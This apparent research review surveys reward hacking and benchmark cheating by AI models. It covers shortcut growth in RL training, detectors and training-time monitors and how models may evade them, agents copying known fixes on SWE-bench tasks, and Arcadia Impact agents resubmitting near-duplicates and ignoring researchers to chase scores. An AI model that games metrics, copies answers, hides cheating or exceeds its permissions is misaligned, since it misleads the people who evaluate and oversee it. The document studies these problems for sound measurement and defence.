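| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Two further runs, with the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, showed no hacking. The researchers suspect those features were too rare in the model's ordinary answers for training to find them.

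### Shortcuts that accompany good work

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a shortcut tends to occur in good answers. It is the odds that an answer with a clean score above 0.5 contains the shortcut, divided by the odds that a weaker answer does, over the first 60 steps. For example, the ratio would be 0.53 if 2 percent of good answers and 3.7 percent of weak ones contained self-praise. On each dataset, the shortcuts with higher odds ratios appeared earlier.

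The Price equation suggests a reason. Early in training, reward mostly follows quality, so training promotes traits that are more common in good answers. Self-praise was more common in weak answers, so learning to write better ones pushed it down while the bonus pushed it up.

Soubki and colleagues saw a related effect, which they call "hitchhiking" and distinguish from reward hacking because the reward was correct. They trained a very small model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from "another person", and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right only 10 or 25 percent of the time (25 percent is chance with four options), wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end.

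The evidence from CHERRL is limited, with only three runs per dataset. With *α* changed to 0.3 or 1.0, the format run on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical run on HealthBench, but hacking began more than 180 steps later in the format run. The ratio may help rank shortcuts within one task, but it doesn't predict when hacking will begin across tasks.

### Fast and slow growth

In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after onset. It rose much faster in the lexical run on HealthBench, reaching 20 percent at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. In the sixth run, format bias on VerInstruct, it rose more slowly, reaching 20 percent at step 171 and 30 percent only at step 311. An evaluator who tested both models every ten steps during these periods would have seen shortcut use grow about 20 points between tests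 in the lexical run and less than one point in the format run.

The researchers attribute the difference to how hard each pattern is to produce. When they simply asked Qwen3-4B for each one, it produced the lexical pattern in every trial, self-praise in 95 percent and the format in only 66 percent. A larger bonus did not make it learn the format faster. The climb from 20 to 30 percent took about 140 steps whether *α* was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the lexical run, a larger bonus did make hacking start earlier.

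Slow growth also makes it hard to tell when gaming began. The interval for the start of gaming in the format run is 142 steps wide, compared with 4 to 14 steps for the four sharpest runs. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or an established one, without knowing which training step each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 of them. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels, so people could recognise these shortcuts but sometimes differed on how established they were.

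### Losses on other tests

The researchers then tested the trained models without the bonus. The table shows IFBench scores for the models trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for those trained on HealthBench. IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
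| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With format bias | 27.3 | – |
| With tone bias | – | 43.2 |

Every biased model did worse than the one trained with the clean judge. On IFBench, all three biased models also scored below the untrained model, but on HealthBench the lexical and tone models scored slightly above it.

Another benchmark can fail to show the damage if it rewards the same habits. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the model trained to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences that training had exploited. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) also found that the usual performance score sometimes held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut spread.

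### Dating the start from the outputs

An outside reviewer would not have the two separate scores that CHERRL records. CHERRL therefore introduces a detection agent, RHDA, that sees only the prompts, the criteria, the model's outputs and the combined score at each training step. RHDA samples outputs from early, middle and late in the run and looks for changes. When it finds a candidate, such as a stock phrase, it counts how often the phrase occurs at widely spaced steps, then examines the stretch where the count rises more closely.

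The best version of RHDA missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Most of the total error came from the slow format run, where its estimate of step 383 still fell within the interval. General coding agents that were given the same files and could also compare steps missed by an average of 33 to 70 steps. One of them used the same underlying model as the best RHDA, so the search procedure seems to account for part of the improvement.

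The researchers also tried monitors that judge one step at a time. These monitors read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the model's written reasoning, and decided whether each step looked suspicious. They raised no alarm in three of the six runs, all on HealthBench. When they were also shown the score, they missed the same three runs, and their estimates for the other three were further off.

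A medical answer that ends by inviting further questions is normal, so a monitor cannot detect this shortcut from a single training step. The evidence is that such endings were rare early in training and became routine later. Comparing only the first and last steps is not enough either. An early version of RHDA did this on the VerInstruct lexical run and put the onset at the final step, 631, where the shortcut was obvious, instead of at step 116, where it began.

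The comparison with the one-step monitors is not quite fair, because RHDA processed about 17 times as much text. All six runs contained hacking, so the test did not measure how often RHDA would raise a false alarm in a run without it. The experiment also used only one small model, with one bias per run. Several weak shortcuts growing together would probably be harder to separate, particularly if some began to spread as others levelled off.

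### Signs inside the model

Some shortcuts leave little trace in a model's written reasoning. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A model trained on these prompts learned to write plausible reasoning that reached the planted answer without mentioning that it was in the prompt.

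The GRIFT method uses the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a given response more likely. GRIFT calculates the gradient for five of the model's layers and compresses it into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, then reads 16 typical responses from each group to identify which group contains the hacking responses.

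GRIFT reliably detected hacking on the maths problems from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant at around step 20. Two rival methods did poorly in those early steps, with F1 scores of at most 53 and 43 percent. F1 combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. GRIFT scored around 80 percent on programming and logic problems, again ahead of both rivals.

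GRIFT compares responses from the same checkpoint, so it needs a reasonable number of honest ones. Its accuracy fell once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, so it is most useful while gaming is still spreading. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors often lack.

Wang and colleagues detected the gaming early and tried to repair the model. They stopped ordinary training at step 10, when the model's true accuracy on the maths problems was 30.5 percent, and then trained it only on correct responses that GRIFT classed as honest. True accuracy rose to 37.1 percent. When they let ordinary training continue instead, true accuracy fell to 5.7 percent, although the model still scored 67.9 percent on prompts that contained the planted answers. A model trained without the loophole reached 48.4 percent.

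### Intervening during training

Another option is to penalise gaming as it happens. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that reads a coding model's internal states while the model writes. With a strong penalty based on this monitor, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also found that monitors should be trained on attempted shortcuts as well as successful ones. If a model deletes one failing test but another still fails, its score doesn't change, even though it tried to cheat. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating rated an attempted shortcut as more suspicious than an honest solution to the same problem 13 to 65 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Monitors trained on attempts did so at least 96 percent of the time. This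 could help detect gradual gaming, since failed attempts may become common before the score changes.

A model can learn to evade a monitor used in its training loop, so fewer alarms may mean either less gaming or better-hidden gaming. Wong and colleagues looked for designs that reduce this risk and tried them in two settings where the model gradually learns the shortcut. In the first, the model answers patients' questions and earns full reward for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, but half reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The model sometimes agreed with mistaken suggestions even before training, so the researchers measured how often it did so instead of whether hacking had started in a run.

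A basic monitor that read the model's internal activations did not reduce this behaviour, and an AI judge reduced it only partly. The researchers then made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. For the activation monitor, they also discarded suspicious answers instead of penalising them. With these changes, both monitors cut agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no drop in correct answers.

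The other setting asks for short biographies and rewards detail, accuracy and quality, which the model exploits by adding many false facts. The improved AI judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the activation monitor cut it by only 9. The monitor had detected 68 percent of the false biographies in its own training data, but it detected only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged as the model changed.

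## How much of the rise in coding scores came from looked-up answers?

A model can keep using shortcuts it learned in training after release, so gaming can also grow from one release to the next. The best measurements of this growth come from coding benchmarks, because many of their answers are on the public web and an evaluator can block access to them and rerun the test. When the coding-tool company Cursor did this with three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, about 60 percent of their gain on one benchmark disappeared.

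### Why tests built from old bugs leak

In SWE-bench and its successors, the agent has to repair bugs that a project's programmers have already fixed. If the project is public, the fix is available in the current version of the code, in the discussion where the programmers approved it, and often in copies on other sites. The test environment may also contain the fix if the agent's copy of the project includes changes made after the bug, as it did for IQuest-Coder and Laguna M.1.

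Smaller clues can tell an agent that an answer exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The copy of jq installed in the test environment already included the fix. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it concluded that someone had fixed it and began looking for the fix.

None of this mattered much while agents were poor at searching. Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI argue in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) that a weakness can be harmless when a benchmark is released and become exploitable as agents improve. Scores can therefore become more inflated even if the benchmark doesn't change.

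### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Public answers can also reach a model before the test, through its training data. OpenAI gave this as one of two reasons when it announced on 23 February 2026 that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released eighteen months earlier. To find out what models remembered, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, varying its prompts over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

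OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Some required a specific function name that the bug report didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so an agent that didn't already know the fixes would have trouble scoring much above 84 percent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 percent.

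Memory is especially useful on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the fix can also supply a function name that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that was described in the software's release notes but not named in the task. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks amount to 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory could account for a rise of that size, but these results don't show that it did, because earlier models may have had the same advantage.

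The Decoder suggested that the withdrawal may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a Scale AI benchmark where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI retracted it in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing either audit's labels for individual tasks, which outsiders would need to recalculate old scores without the faulty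 tasks.

OpenAI criticised the two benchmarks for faulty tasks and memorised answers, not for answers that agents look up during the test. Moving to SWE-Bench Pro reduced memorisation but left the fixes available on the web.

### Cursor's sealed rerun

Jain first had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max, Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and the full trajectory but not whether the attempt had passed, so the outcome could not bias its judgment. In 57 percent of the attempts, the model found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9 percent, it took the fix from the project's history. The model had retrieved the answer in 63 percent of the attempts that passed.

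Jain then repeated the evaluation in a sealed harness that replaced the project's history with a single snapshot and restored the original only for scoring. The harness also blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. The table gives the results for the Opus models at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

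| Model | Standard score | Sealed score | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 8.9 |

The inflation figures are calculated from unrounded scores. The standard score rose by 14.8 points but the sealed score by only 6.0, so 60 percent of the gain depended on access to the web and the project history. Opus 4.7 gained 8.5 points over its predecessor on the standard score and 4.4 on the sealed score. Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 and 1.6. A 1.6-point difference could be chance, given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on a similar benchmark.

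The standard scores alone don't look suspicious. The second gain is a little smaller than the first, which is normal as scores approach 100 percent. Both gains are ordinary for a new release at a time when the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro were rising by about seven points a month. Inflation grew by a similar amount each time, 4.1 points and then 4.8, so it didn't cause an obvious jump in the scores.

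The 60 percent figure applies only to the maximum effort setting. At the "high" setting, two levels lower, the standard score rose from 76.1 to 83.1 and the sealed score from 75.2 to 79.3, so about 42 percent of the gain disappeared. A model may have more opportunity to search at maximum effort. But inflation doesn't rise steadily with effort, since Opus 4.8 had more at the lowest setting (5.2 points) than at the high one (3.8).

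Sealing the test also changed the ranking of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain tried. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. A buyer using the standard scores would have preferred Composer 2.5 to Opus 4.6, even though Opus scored 4.5 points higher in the sealed test.

The differences on SWE-Bench Pro were larger. Sealing lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, Opus 4.8 Max's by 14.1 points and Composer 2.5's by 20.7 points. Looked-up answers therefore added at least 13 points to Opus's gain between versions 4.6 and 4.8.

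### Looking up an answer the model could have found

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent in the sealed harness, a smaller drop than one might expect given that 63 percent of its original passes used looked-up answers. On 731 tasks, 87.1 percent is about 637 passes, of which about 401 were looked up. The sealed score is about 534 passes, or 103 fewer. Even if all the lost passes were among those 401, the agent still solved about 300 of them, or three quarters, without looking up the answer.

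The relation between the two measures is

inflation = *S* × *g* × (1 − *r*)

where *S* is the standard score, *g* is the integrity gap (the unearned share of passes) and *r* is the share of unearned passes that the system can replace with honest ones when the shortcuts are closed. For Opus 4.8, 87.1 × 0.63 × (1 − *r*) = 14.1, so *r* is about 0.74. This assumes that the agent still passes the tasks it had solved honestly and still fails the ones it had failed. Neither will hold exactly, because results vary between runs.

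Subtracting the retrieved passes would lower Opus 4.8's score to 32 percent and put inflation at 55 points, almost four times the rerun's figure. Presumably the agent often looked up fixes it could have written, because copying was easier and the verifier gave full credit either way. The integrity gap and inflation can even move in opposite directions. If a later model could solve every task but still looked up 70 percent of the answers, it would have a larger integrity gap than Opus 4.8 but no inflation.

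The faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro also make the sealed score harder to interpret. The company's two reviews judged 27 and 34 percent of the public tasks to be broken, so at most 73 percent were sound, yet Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent. Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Others require details that the problem statement leaves out, and the most reliable way to get them is to look up the original fix. A pass obtained that way never showed any skill, so the sealed harness removes inflation when it prevents one. But the sealed score may then understate how often the model writes correct code.

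### Scale AI's counts across model generations

Cursor's auditor examined only one model on SWE-Bench Pro. Luo and colleagues judged 3,810 passing attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They counted unearned passes and a stricter subset they call violations. A pass counts as a violation only if there is evidence that the model deliberately used a specific trick that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. The table covers SWE-Bench Pro, where the changes were largest. It includes only tasks that all the earlier models from the same company passed, and the newest model's row includes only those that it also passed.

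| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | 95% interval | Integrity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 15–38% | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 60–84% | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 4–25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 1–7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 59–76% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–4% | 4% |

Violations rose steeply and then fell steeply in both companies' models. The two series use different tasks and harnesses, so GPT-6 Astra's 0 percent is a fall from GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 percent and can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's rate. The choice of measure matters most for GPT-5.1 Codex, because nearly 30 percent of its passes were unearned but hardly any of those showed a deliberate trick. Counting only violations would miss those passes and overstate how much worse GPT-5.6 Sol was by comparison.

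On the other four benchmarks, no model had violations on more than 13 percent of the tasks compared. The steep rise therefore seems to come more from ready-made fixes being available than from a general increase in cheating. The fall also fits this explanation, as cases of agents taking the answer from a project's history across all five benchmarks fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra.

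Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better alignment. They used records of existing runs and did not equalize the models' access to the project history or the internet, so a newer model may have stopped copying the fix because it could no longer reach it. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the other models in the table had one, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt broke the rules. The extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's rate, so with equal attempts the rise to Fable 5 would have been even steeper.

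The cheating rates also count only passes, so if a model stops copying a fix and then fails the task, that task drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But Fable 5 had also cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed, or 67 percent, so the change in the set of tasks explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73 to 11 percent.

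These numbers allow another rough check on how many looked-up tasks a model could have solved honestly. Fable 5.1, a closely related model, passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, and it cheated on at most 4 of them, so it solved at least 20 of the 36 honestly. That share is lower than the three quarters estimated for Opus 4.8, but it again means that the integrity gap was much larger than inflation.

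The effect on the pass rate is striking. Of the 70 tasks that Scale AI gave both models, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 only 36, so the newer model looks much worse. But the number of passes without a violation rose from 13 to 32. Fable 5 might have solved many of the other 39 honestly if it had tried, so this is no proof that Fable 5.1 is the better programmer. It does show that a decline in cheating can hide progress, much as an increase can imitate it. (The pass rates are not typical benchmark scores. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, which neither would do on the full benchmark.)

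### Objections to the measurements

A sealed harness can block legitimate help along with the answers. Programmers read documentation on the web and look through a project's history to learn why the code is written as it is, and Cursor's harness blocked both. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow such access because they are meant to test how well an agent uses it.

Opus 4.6 lost access to the same documentation and history, but its score fell by less than 1 point on both benchmarks, which suggests that this objection explains little of the difference. Newer models may make better use of legitimate sources, so they could lose more without them. But the auditor found Opus 4.8 copying known fixes in more than half of its attempts, so copying is the more likely explanation for most of its 14-point drop. A harness that blocked only the fixes and left the documentation available would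 settle the question, but it would be hard to build because the fixes appear in so many places.

The amount of inflation also depends on the setup. Jain saw more attempts at cheating when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used versions of the test environments from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history. An evaluator using the current versions would find less copying from that history. The total might not fall much, since copying from the web was about six times as common, and Poolside's agent turned to the web once its local copy of the fixes was gone.

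The pattern also differed between model families. In Cursor's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.1 to 3.8 points lower when sealed. At the highest effort setting Jain lists for these two models, the standard score fell from 79.0 for GPT-5.4 to 77.8 for GPT-5.5, and the sealed score also fell. At the next setting down, the standard score rose by 0.5 points and the sealed score by 1.4, so looked-up answers do not explain that rise.

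That exception ended with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had violations on 68 percent of the matched tasks in Scale AI's study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts to cheat, and it considered the performance figures barely usable. Smaller gaps in one generation of models therefore don't guarantee that the next generation will have them too.

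Both companies behind the main measurements have a commercial interest in the results. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that outsiders cannot check the scores companies report on such internal tests. Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, so it benefits if people believe that careful maintenance can keep a benchmark useful. But both companies also reported results that reflect badly on their own products. Cursor reported the largest SWE-Bench Pro gap in its study for its own model, and Scale AI reported that one model had cheated on nearly three quarters of the matched tasks in its own benchmark.

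AISI, which has no such product to promote, reports that every model it has tested for cheating has tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. This supports the claim that cheating is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many points cheating adds to a coding score.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public safety tests that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Gray Swan's release lists five recent models from the two companies with cheating rates below 10 percent. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate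 of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent. Not all recent models have improved this way, since Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells security services to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. But Google DeepMind and xAI are also customers, and their models did badly, so favouritism toward customers would not explain the ranking.

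OpenAI's own tests support this. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also counted about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

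Outside testing provides some support for the improvement in coding. At the security firm Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on real programming tasks, and a check for cheating flagged 16 cases and cleared all of them. The model produced working code on 82.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 67.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 14.5-point gain, with no confirmed cheating by the newer model, is almost the same size as the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

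Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety tested a wider range of work in *CheatBench*. Most of their tasks contain a planted clue that leads toward the answer. For example, an agent might have to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. An agent cheats if it tries to read or use the file, but not if it only notices the clue. For coding, they used up to 20 SWE-Bench Pro tasks per model, with the project history and GitHub available, and told the agent that the task was part of a job interview. The table shows the percentage of coding tasks on which each model cheated and its average cheating rate across all ten categories of work.

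| Model | Coding tasks | Ten-category average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 78 |

The coding results agree well with Scale AI's, which were 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and 0 for GPT-6 Astra. They also help address unequal access, because Phan and colleagues deliberately left the fixes accessible, and GPT-6 Astra did not look for them. But with only about 20 tasks, finding no cases is still compatible with a true rate as high as 16 percent, and the mention of a job interview may have discouraged copying.

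Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still looked for existing fixes on at least half of the coding tasks. A leaderboard that gives every model web access would therefore compare scores inflated by very different amounts.

GPT-6 Astra behaved worse in the rest of the benchmark, cheating in 90 percent of the mathematical research episodes and in all of those that required tedious calculation without code. OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid the well-known leak in coding tests without removing its general tendency to cheat, but these results cannot show that. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the particular opportunities they had planted, and is not evidence of honesty.

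Some older models cheated less than a newer one, so developers are not simply training cheating away over time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much older than GPT-6 Astra, never cheated on the coding tasks. On a matched set of other tasks, they cheated less often than Astra because they found fewer of the planted clues and followed up fewer of those they found.

The wording of the instructions may partly explain why Gray Swan's cheating rates are low and CheatBench's are high. CheatBench usually doesn't state that it expects honest work. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate fell from 47 to 3 percent and Fable 5.1's from 46 to 13, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's was still 59 percent. Agents that said they suspected a test of honesty cheated in 75 percent of episodes, compared with 62 percent for the rest.

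## What happens when AI agents search for higher scores on their own?

In the coding tests above, each model had one or a few attempts at a task. Developers now also let agents search for better solutions to a single problem for hours or days, with hundreds of submissions. The shortcuts described so far can raise the score in these searches too. Luck can also raise it, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep the luckiest ones.

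### A curve that cannot fall

In the basic loop, an agent proposes a change, a metric scores the result, and the agent keeps the new version if it beats the best score so far. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up a well-known version called "autoresearch" to speed up training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster, so at least part of the gain was real.

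People usually follow a search on a plot of the best score so far:

*B*<sub>t</sub> = max(*B*<sub>t−1</sub>, *S*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>t</sub> is the score of submission *t*. The line can never go down, because it stays flat when a submission scores below the previous best.

*AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks that Bespoke Labs published in September 2026, shows that a plot of an agent's best validation score so far can hide a drop on a hidden test. Agents have 24 hours per task and see a validation score after every submission. Whenever a submission sets a new best, the harness also runs it on the hidden test and keeps the result from the agent. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 worked on making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. Its best validation score could only rise, since only a higher score could replace it, but the hidden score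 of the same submissions fell at one point.

Long searches can still produce real progress. Average hidden-test results on these tasks kept improving throughout the 24 hours. But models that submitted more often did not do better, and some spent much of their time on small adjustments. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing but tune the settings of an existing method in 56 percent of rounds, compared with 7 percent for Fable 5.1.

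### Arcadia Impact's research runs

The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact uses such searches for its own research and described three of them in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the metric. They submit findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and the system scores each one on a held-out test whose contents the agents are not meant to see. The scores go on a leaderboard, and the agents can read each other's submissions. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

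In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle. A model that has learned a bundle should be able to supply the rest when it sees only some of the items. The metric was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well and all the agents had stayed focused.

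The team then used "check-ins", copying an agent's conversation during the run and asking the copy what it was working on. A judge model rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. Low ratings led the team to three agents. One had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had called the public metric "uninformative" and begun optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out metric was "noise-dominated" and made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

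The Arcadia team considers this minor cheating that did not spoil the run. That is plausible, since ten near-duplicates can raise a score only slightly by luck, and this score had already climbed a long way. But the team also says subtle cheating is the most important kind to catch, and it suspects that researchers who have already formed an impression of a run will ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

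In another run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that the AI safety community had been "parasitised by Claude", meaning that researchers were adopting the model's opinions. AI judges scored each draft. The team hoped the agents would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed except in wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out how the judges behaved and found their scoring noisy. They all ended up resubmitting the same text until it happened to get a higher score.

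When the researchers intervened to ask for proper research, the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different Claude model and no interventions went much the same way, though it included some real work. One agent that restarted with an empty memory began collecting data from a discussion forum, but went back to chasing the score after it lost first place on the leaderboard. The team notes that the agents may have taken the request for a one-sided essay as a sign that honesty didn't matter.

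In the most successful run, the metric failed. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and their submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately. With no higher score to reach, they invented harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. A repeat of the run gave similar results. Two runs of one task aren't enough to show that agents generally do better without a score to raise, but the results contrast strikingly with the blog post.

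The team acknowledges that the model can lie in check-ins. The submissions are better evidence, because anyone can count the near-duplicates. A reader commented on the post that they had allowed Claude Fable 20 submissions and told it that only a hidden test counted. The last 13 submissions used the same algorithm with different random seeds.

### How much luck can add

Suppose an agent submits one unchanged solution 200 times, about as many submissions as an Arcadia run produces. Its true average score is 70, and random variation in the scoring has a standard deviation of 2 points. The first submission is automatically the best so far. The second has a one in two chance of beating it. The third has a one in three chance of being the highest, because any of the three is equally likely to be. The expected number of records is therefore

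1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9

On average, the best of the 200 scores is about 2.7 standard deviations above the true mean, so the plot ends at about 75.5. The table shows how the best score grows.

| Submissions of the same solution | Expected records, counting the first | Best score above the true mean (standard deviations) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 73.1 |
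| 50 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 74.5 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 75.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 76.5 |

More than half of the rise comes in the first ten submissions, and each new record then takes longer to arrive. Real research often slows in the same way when the easy improvements run out, so the curve's shape would not look odd.

A search keeps the high scores and discards the low ones, so noise nearly always inflates its best score, whereas noise in a single evaluation can push the score either way. Scoring the winning submission again removes this inflation, and in the example the new score would be about 70.

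The same thing happens in an honest search, where the submissions really differ. If the true quality of the candidates varies with standard deviation *s* and the measurement noise has standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* at 1 point and *e* at 2, the share is one fifth. The best of 200 candidates would appear about 6.1 points better than the average one, but only 1.2 of those points would be real. Statisticians call this shortfall the winner's curse. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

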